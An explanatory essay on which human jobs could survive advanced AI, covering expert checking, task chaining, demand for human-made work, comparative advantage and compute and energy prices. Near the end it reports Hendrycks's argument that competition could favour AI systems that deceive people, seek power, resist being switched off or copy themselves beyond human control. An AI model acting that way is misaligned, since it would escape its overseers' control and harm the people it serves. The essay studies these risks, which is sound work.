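Catalini and his co-authors consider the human advantage temporary, and write that "this moat is highly fluid". Every correction an expert makes can become training data for a system that replaces her, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to help loses her pay today, while other experts keep supplying the data.

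The supply of experts may also shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing it. If AI takes the routine work, fewer beginners get that practice. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Training fewer beginners now could make experienced checkers scarcer and better paid for a while, but it could also push firms to automate the checking.

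Automated checking still works badly on complex projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human judges'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% against 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave the new ones pass rates two to three times as high as the human judges did.

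In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and unfinished. Detecting this required opening the 3D model in the right program. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI judges fail because today's agents are bad at using such software. That weakness is a delay, since AI could get better at using design software without getting worse at anything else. The errors that accurate AI models share may take longer to remove.

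Some people already earn money by correcting AI's work. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a survey published in September 2026, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced, but 28.7% said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes a Guardian report of an 87% rise in listings for such repair work and of complaints from freelancers that clients offered too little for it. These jobs exist because AI makes mistakes, and they are a defensible role only if they pay enough to live on.

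Other freelancers may do better. In the PYMNTS survey, 45% had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets for projects related to AI. Both companies benefit if freelancers and their clients adopt AI. Larger budgets for one kind of project also don't show that freelancers earn more overall.

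Taking responsibility for work is a separate service from checking it. A patient may want a doctor who can lose her licence, and a company may want an auditor it can sue. Catalini and his co-authors expect this service to become valuable, but they also expect AI firms to sell insured results. If an AI tax service makes a serious mistake in one return out of a thousand, and each mistake costs $20,000 to fix, covering the mistakes costs an average of $20 per return. If an accountant charges $150 to check and sign a return, customers will probably choose the insured service, even though no individual is responsible for the result.

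Copying makes such insurance harder to provide, because a fault in one model can affect every client in the same week, and the insurer has to keep enough money to pay all those claims. This favours people to some extent, but large insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage thousands of houses at once.

Where the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility, that person keeps the work whatever the insurance costs, but the role then depends on legal protection rather than on an advantage over AI.

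Catalini and his co-authors list two further human roles: settling conflicts between values and working where nobody yet has reliable data. They expect the work without reliable data to shrink as AI gets better at simulating the world. Settling conflicts between values will probably always need people, since someone has to decide what an AI system is for. But that decision belongs mostly to whoever owns or pays for the system, so it provides few jobs for anyone else.

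### A step inside a longer job

A worker may be unable to keep the part of a job that she does better than AI while leaving the rest to the machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a worker who uses AI for one step writes a request and checks the result, repeating both until the AI succeeds. If one attempt takes t minutes of her time and succeeds with probability q, the step takes her t/q minutes on average. When AI does several steps in a row, she checks only the last one, but the attempt succeeds only if every step does.

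Their example has three steps. The units here are minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | Chance of success | Average time with AI | Quicker on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to whoever is quicker at it, the job takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps, each attempt has a 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, chance of success. The worker spends 4 minutes on each attempt and needs 3.9 attempts on average, so the job takes her 15.6 minutes.

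AI therefore gets step 2, although it fails at that step 70% of the time. In general, AI takes all three steps when

t₃/(q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

is lower than the cost of every other way of dividing the job. Adding step 2 to step 3 would not be worthwhile by itself, because it adds 10.4 minutes of repeated checking to save 6 minutes of manual work. But once AI does step 2, it can do step 1 in the same run. That adds less than a minute and saves 25. Even a person who could do step 2 instantly would lose it, because the other two steps would still take 29.4 minutes if she had to stop the AI between them.

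The result depends on the model's generous assumptions that the AI's computing is free, that the final check catches every error, and that checking three steps takes no longer than checking one. If checking the whole run took more than about 9 minutes instead of 4, dividing the work by skill would be quicker than handing over all three steps. Computing for long agent tasks can also cost hundreds of dollars.

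The order of the steps in a job can also protect people. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps of a job fairly well and two badly. Each step that AI does fairly well takes 8 minutes by hand. An AI attempt takes 6 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time, so the step alone takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI, and the worker does it herself. If the two steps are next to each other, one AI attempt can cover both, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes on average, against 16 by hand. If a step that AI does badly separates them, the person does the whole job. So a nurse whose paperwork comes in short pieces between patients may keep more of it than a clerk who does the same paperwork all day.

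Demirer and colleagues found patterns like these in data on American occupations and business processes. AI did consecutive steps more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different jobs, AI was more likely to do them in jobs where it also did the neighbouring steps. The evidence is weaker because the data on AI use come from Anthropic alone and a language model worked out the order of the steps in the occupational data, though the researchers got consistent results with an order recorded by practitioners.

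Being part of a longer job at best delays a step's automation. The researchers prove that if AI already does step 2 and becomes more reliable at any of the three steps, with costs unchanged, step 2 never goes back to the worker. Because an improvement can make it worthwhile to automate a much longer run of steps, a worker may notice nothing for years and then lose several steps at once.

### Work that people want from people

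Some people who buy a handmade bowl are paying for the potter's part in making it, which AI can't supply however good it becomes. This limit is neither a trade-off nor a delay, because it comes from what the buyer wants and not from any weakness in AI.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, distinguish work that people value for a relationship, such as therapy, care and tutoring, from work that they value for its origin, such as handmade pottery. They cite experiments in which people valued an identical object more when a label called it handmade or the work of a person. In an auction experiment by Mandel and Imas, people valued art less when they believed AI was involved, and even slight involvement lowered its value sharply. These experiments are good evidence that people prefer human work, but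 they don't show how many people could earn a living from that preference.

Suppose a town's furniture buyers support 100 carpenters. AI-run factories then take over most of the market, but one buyer in 20 still wants a carpenter's work and will pay double for it. Five carpenters now earn twice as much, and 95 have to find other work. McGurk and Khachaturov recognise this danger, noting that industrialisation didn't generally make craftsmen's work more valuable and that factories lowered the earnings of many hand workers before displacing them. They think AI may be different because it also floods markets in which buyers care who made a thing, but they have no direct evidence yet of a lasting premium.

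Sport and performance have a similar limit. People still follow chess tournaments between humans, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and they still watch sprinters, though cars are faster. But millions can watch the same match, and people can copy a recorded performance as cheaply as developers copy a model, so a small number of players and performers can satisfy most of the demand.

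Care is different because a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. If patients insist on people, care will need many workers, so it is the best candidate for a large lasting role, though not a certain one. McGurk and Khachaturov note that users already form emotional bonds with AI companions, and they expect human presence to matter more in therapy and education than in companionship. They also note that care workers are disproportionately women, migrants and people on low incomes, who may not receive any extra money customers pay.

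Better AI can still weaken these roles by making imitation easier. If buyers can't tell a potter's bowl from a factory's copy, the factory can sell the copy as handmade at the same price. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat the verification of human work as infrastructure, with checks that protect workers' privacy and bargaining power. Even with verification, tastes may change as people get used to AI.

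### Bacteria and animals

In *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (Scientific American, November 2023), an evolutionary biologist offers a more hopeful comparison. Major innovations in evolution let life occupy new niches without removing all the old ones. When animals developed new ways of living, such as burrowing through the seabed, bacteria survived, and some moved into the animals' guts. People might keep a niche in the same way, since they need oxygen and organic food and machines don't.

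But bacteria survived largely because animals could not do what bacteria do. No animal can turn nitrogen from the air into nutrients, and no large body can copy itself every 20 minutes, as some bacteria can. These are real trade-offs of size and structure, and they keep the two niches from overlapping much. Developers, by contrast, train AI on records of human work so that it can do that work. This makes the overlap between AI and humans large, so even a small advantage for AI is dangerous to humans.

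More than two billion years ago, some bacteria began to release oxygen, which poisoned many others. Descendants of those others still live in mud and animals' guts, where there is little oxygen, but they lost most of the planet's surface. Bacteria as a whole survived, just as humanity could survive the loss of most of its occupations.

The biologist doesn't rely on the bacteria either. The same article imagines two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country focuses on keeping its people comfortable, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful, may take over the first, and might eventually get rid of its own people too. The biologist concludes that people should try to stay economically relevant, because in the long run they can't count on anyone else to keep them alive.

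## If AI were better at everything, would scarce compute still leave people work?

Suppose the delays end and AI does every task better than people, including cleaning hotels and comforting patients. It would still need compute, and a chip running a chemistry project can't run a cleaning robot at the same time. As long as there is too little compute for every task AI could do, its owners have to leave some tasks alone, and people could do those.

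### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other work to do that task than other producers would, even if they are better at it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used the idea to explain trade between countries. In his example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but its lead is larger in wine, so it gains by making wine and buying English cloth.

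Suppose an hour of compute, or an hour of a person's time, produces either of the following.

| Producer | Research | Cleaning | Research given up for each unit of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of compute | 100 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| One hour of a person's time | 1 unit | 5 units | 0.2 units |

Suppose a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 units of cleaning in an hour, while AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 units of cleaning with an hour of compute. A town has 10 compute-hours and 20 person-hours a day, and needs 100 units of cleaning. If AI does the cleaning, it uses all the compute, and the people produce 20 units of research. If the people do the cleaning, AI can use the compute to produce 1,000 units of research. The town should therefore have people do the cleaning, even though AI is better at it.

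This works because AI's lead differs between the two tasks. If AI were exactly 100 times as good at both, each producer would give up the same amount of research to do a given amount of cleaning, and it wouldn't matter who did what.

### Competitors that don't trade

Goldfinches and sparrows make no such exchange. A sparrow eating grain can't eat teasel seed at the same time, so sparrows may leave the teasels alone while grain is plentiful. But well-fed sparrows raise more young, and once they run short of grain they exclude the goldfinches. The sparrows are no worse off, because the goldfinches gave them nothing. In the town, by contrast, each hour of human cleaning frees half a compute-hour, and the town loses 50 units of research if the cleaner leaves.

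Some species do trade. Most land plants exchange sugar for phosphorus with fungi that live in their roots. In 1994, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called such exchanges "biological markets", because organisms in them can choose between partners. Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema applied Ricardo's reasoning to plants and fungi in 1998, and showed that both species can gain from trade even if one is better at acquiring both resources. In 2011, Toby Kiers and colleagues found that plants sent more sugar to fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that the fungi sent more phosphorus to roots that supplied more sugar.

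However, trade protects a specialist only while its partner needs what it supplies. Plants usually support less fungus in phosphorus-rich soil, because their own roots can find enough. Cheap compute could similarly reduce demand for cleaners, because there would be enough of it for AI to do their work too.

### What the work would pay

No employer would pay the cleaner more than it costs to replace her with AI. She cleans 5 units an hour, which AI could do in half a compute-hour, so her wage can reach half the price of a compute-hour but can't stay above it. That limit is $20 an hour if a compute-hour costs $40, and 50 cents if it costs $1.

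She gets the full amount only if the town needs more cleaning than people can do, so that AI does the rest and sets the price. If there are more cleaners than the town needs, they compete for the work and the wage falls. It can fall as low as what she could earn from research, which is a hundredth of the price of a compute-hour, or 40 cents when compute costs $40.

A worker's cost of living is like the break-even level R*, because it is the least she needs to keep going. If she needs $60 a day and works eight hours, she breaks even at $7.50 an hour.

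| Price of a compute-hour | Highest wage | Highest income for an eight-hour day | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20.00 | $160 | Yes |
| $15 | $7.50 | $60 | Just |
| $5 | $2.50 | $20 | No |
| $1 | $0.50 | $4 | No |

In every row she still has a comparative advantage in cleaning. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that comparative advantage leaves some human work with value but doesn't determine how much that work pays or how many jobs there are. She is therefore guaranteed a task, but her role is defensible only if it also pays enough to support her.

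Her living costs may fall too. Suppose that, of her $60 in daily costs, she spends $40 on things that AI makes, whose prices fall in proportion to the price of compute, and $20 on land and energy. When the price of compute falls from $40 to $1, she needs $21 a day and earns $4. If AI made everything she buys, she would need only $1.50 a day, and her $4 would buy what $160 did before. So a wage of 50 cents is too low to live on only if some of the things she needs don't get cheaper along with compute.

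The limit also depends on the task at which AI's lead over her is smallest. AI getting better at research doesn't lower the limit. But if better robots let a compute-hour produce 500 units of cleaning instead of 10, she could earn only a hundredth of the price of a compute-hour, or 40 cents when compute costs $40. Slow progress by AI in physical work would therefore help hold up her wage for a time.

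### Smith's doctor

The best-known argument that scarce compute would still leave people work comes from the economics writer Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, one gigaflop of compute (a measure of processing capacity) can give a patient an appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. Moving the compute from engineering to medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

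Many readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, and that richer people spend more, which raises the price of AI's best uses. The cost of diverting AI to a lesser use would then keep growing.

But the example works only while engineering is worth so much more than medicine. If firms buy enough chips, they will run out of $2,000 engineering projects and the price of a gigaflop, P, will fall. A patient who pays P for an AI appointment gains $1,000 − P, and one who pays a human doctor a fee F gains $200 − F. The human doctor gets the patient only if F is less than P − $800. If P is $900, the doctor can charge up to $100. If P is below $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the doctor worked for free.

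She does worse than the cleaner because two slow cleaners can do the work of a fast one, but several poor appointments don't add up to a good one. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman raised this objection to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that nobody will want a human surgeon if AI surgeons have a higher success rate.

Newman adds that people may waste materials and equipment. If a robot saves 95% of a $1,000 crop and a person saves 85%, hiring the person loses the farmer $100 of crop, whatever she charges. Explaining a job to someone also takes time, and an AI might do the job itself in less. If instructing the cleaner and checking her work used a tenth of a compute-hour for each hour she cleaned, the most she could earn would fall from 50% of the price of compute to 40%.

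People may also need years to move into the work where they now have a comparative advantage. Smith himself worries that AI could take over medicine for ten years, and that medical schools could close before other uses of compute become so valuable that human doctors are needed again.

### Restrepo's long run

The economist whose model Bara adapted for physical work comes to a conclusion between those of Smith and his critics. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and, unlike Bara, that enough of it can do any physical task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, without which it can. Food and energy production are his likely examples of the former, and crafts and hospitality of the latter. (He also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

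Eventually AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI did only research and people did only cleaning, research would grow a thousandfold while cleaning stayed the same. If growth depends on both, the town would do better to move some compute to cleaning. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which, as Restrepo points out, never required both countries to specialise. A very large country makes both goods, and its costs then determine the price of each.

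From that point on, total output is roughly

A × (Q + human labour measured in compute),

where Q is the amount of compute and A is the output that each unit of compute adds. A worker's wage is A multiplied by the compute needed to replace her, which is half a compute-hour for each hour of cleaning. Since A settles at a fixed value, so does the wage. When a shortage of compute is what holds automation back, A falls towards that value. Smith expects AI's alternative uses to become ever more valuable, but in Restrepo's model an extra unit of compute becomes less valuable before levelling off.

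Supplementary work pays even less. Firms leave it to people because they do it so cheaply that automating it isn't worth the compute. Restrepo counts a therapist's "human touch" as supplementary, assuming that enough compute would make up for its absence. That assumption doesn't fit customers who value having a human for its own sake, like the buyers of handmade bowls.

Workers' wages can hold steady while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. The town's 20 person-hours are worth 10 compute-hours, so if the town also has 10 compute-hours, people earn half of all income. With 1,000 compute-hours they earn 1%, and with 100,000 they earn 0.01%. Restrepo puts the world's current computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Most income would then go to the owners of compute, and he suggests taxing that income to pay for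 a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before. If workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce, they would leave, so competition must give workers as a group at least their old wages. The proof covers only the total, so some workers could still lose a great deal while others gained.

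The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and fuel, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that wouldn't help a worker who rents her home and owns no land.

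### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. He uses a standard formula in which workers, machines and other inputs each receive a fixed share of income, and treats AI as additional workers. If machine owners receive a third of income and the number of workers grows a thousandfold with no new machines, wages fall to a tenth of their old level. Wages recover fully if the stock of machines also grows a thousandfold.

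Land prevents a full recovery, because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose landowners receive 10% of income. Then wages settle at about half their old level even if workers and machines both increase a thousandfold, and at about a quarter after a millionfold increase. Barnett adds that AI could speed up innovation enough to outweigh these losses, since better technology lets the same land support more output.

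The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok disagrees that adding AI is the same as adding more workers. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one is better than the other by the same factor at everything. The studies he cites find that even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes, and people and AI differ far more. When AI's lead varies between tasks, more AI makes each person more productive, because a person who does the cleaning, for example, frees compute for research.

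Tabarrok admits that higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises. In the town, once AI is cleaning floors too, a thousand extra compute-hours don't raise the value of anyone's floor. He relies on two other forces to hold wages up. New technology and machines make workers more productive, as tractors did for farmers, and AI's owners will spend much of their income on things that people make.

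### What happened to the horses

Critics of these arguments often point out that horses also had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived. According to Our World in Data, the world now has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer.

Tabarrok thinks horses were a special case. He argues that engines beat them by about the same factor at every job, so horses had nothing to specialise in. Horses also couldn't drive tractors, and people spent the extra income from mechanisation on things that horses couldn't provide.

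His claim about engines is doubtful. A horse can find its way home, feed itself on grass, heal from small injuries and produce more horses, none of which an engine can do, yet engines replaced most horses. If an engine has 100 times a horse's power and 10 times its pulling force, and costs less to keep, someone who wants either will buy the engine, even though its lead in power is larger.

Tabarrok's other differences are stronger. A person can learn to operate the machine that replaced her and can own a share in it. The clearest danger he sees is expensive robots with only human-level intelligence. They would replace many workers without making society much richer, so there would be less new spending on human work.

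Smith argues that horses were replaced because of what it took to keep them. Their food became cheaper, but stables took up expensive city land, and looking after horses took people's time. Cars made better use of that land and time. He says people might likewise become too expensive to keep if AI needed the energy and land they live on.

### Who gets the energy?

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether compute can expand by using resources that people need. If chips are scarce for reasons unrelated to people's food, fuel or land, the price of compute stays high and wages can stay high too. But if anyone can turn more energy and land into more compute, its price falls towards the cost of producing it, and its owners can outbid people for energy and land.

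Suppose energy is the only scarce resource and a compute-hour uses one kilowatt-hour. The cleaner saves half a compute-hour for each hour she works, so her wage buys at most half a kilowatt-hour, or 4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour day. The food she eats contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours a day, and in rich countries growing, transporting and cooking it takes several times as much again, so she couldn't also heat a home. If better chips halved the energy a compute-hour uses, her wage would buy half as much.

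Smith cites Rock's law, which says the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that compute has bottlenecks of its own. Energy prices haven't risen like that, so something else must be making factories more expensive. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a 2024 exchange of emails, Newman asked why this should limit the total number of chips, since companies could keep building the previous kind of factory if a new kind became too expensive for anyone to build. Smith agreed. Rising factory costs may slow improvements in chips, but they don't obviously limit how many the world can make.

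The two also agreed that human work would be plentiful if something limited how efficiently society could turn its resources into more AI. A government could impose such a limit, for instance by capping data centres' electricity use, or it could share out the income from natural resources so that people needed jobs less. Without a limit or shared income, many people might become destitute if AI could do everything people can. Smith said that whether there was a natural limit depended on the technology, while Newman didn't expect a serious one.

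Smith now puts more weight on this condition. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he wrote that the danger was AI using up the land and energy that people need, and he called for laws to prevent it. Resources have sometimes gone to the highest bidder at the expense of people living nearby. His examples are the farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water, and the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

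A limit on data centres would help the cleaner by keeping compute expensive. If the price stayed at $40 instead of falling to $1, she could still earn $20 an hour. Her clients would still be free to use AI, so her role would be defensible, but only while the limit lasted. The town would also lose whatever the extra compute could have produced.

### Who decides how many copies run?

An AI differs in an important way from the generalist in the two-food model, whose numbers grow automatically with its food. Earning money doesn't by itself produce more copies of an AI. A person or firm has to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and decide to run another copy. Software that nobody pays for stops running, however capable it is.

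Competition between firms can still produce much the same growth. If a compute-hour sells for $40 and costs $1 to supply, each supplier can profit by adding more, so suppliers keep adding compute until the price approaches $1. This can push cleaners' wages down to 50 cents even if no supplier intends it. A supplier without competitors might hold back compute to keep the price at $40, which would also protect cleaners' wages.

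Buyers have more influence over what kind of AI spreads. They can refuse a rude tutor or a dangerous car, and some will pay extra for a human. But guests who choose a cheaper hotel room don't usually ask who cleaned it, so the hotel's choice of cleaner depends mostly on cost.

### Selection or domestication?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition is a form of natural selection. His three conditions for natural selection are that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, even if they aren't exact copies, and that some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because they differ from one another, developers reuse successful designs and data, and useful systems get more customers.

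Hendrycks describes how competition could take control away from people in small steps. A company checks its AI's advertisements carefully, finds no mistakes for a year, and stops checking. It then gives the AI a vaguer goal and access to a bank account. Rivals that keep more people in charge are slower and lose business. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told never to break it, so it may do better in the market. Hendrycks expects this kind of selection to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, even if few developers want them.

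Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI over people. He also thinks the gap will widen, since a computer that thinks a million times faster than a person could do 11 days' worth of human thinking in a second. On this view, people could lose both their jobs and the ability to limit AI's use of energy and land, the remedy Smith and Newman agreed on. That would be close to what ecologists call competitive exclusion.

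In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to train, copy and discontinue. Engineers also copy ideas between rival systems and redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI's development less like evolution in the wild.

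They add that market competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate all of them. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and its developers understand its workings less well.

They acknowledge that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. They agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself and competes for resources without human control. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. In *What Does AI Want?*, a 2026 reply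 to that paper, Boudry still holds that present AI is fully domesticated, but he supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of agents that copy themselves.

If AI did go feral, the ecological theory would apply much more directly. A program that obtained its own chips and electricity wouldn't need customers, so people couldn't stop it by refusing to buy. It would also have no reason to leave them the energy they live on unless they had something to trade.

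Domestication makes that outcome less likely, but it doesn't protect anyone's job. Tractors replaced horses even though they had no goals and couldn't reproduce by themselves. Farmers bought them because they were useful, and bred fewer horses. Likewise, an obedient AI could put the cleaner out of work by doing what the hotel asks. Unlike the horses, she can vote for a limit on data centres or a share of the income from them, which could keep her fed and housed even if no employer had any use for her work.
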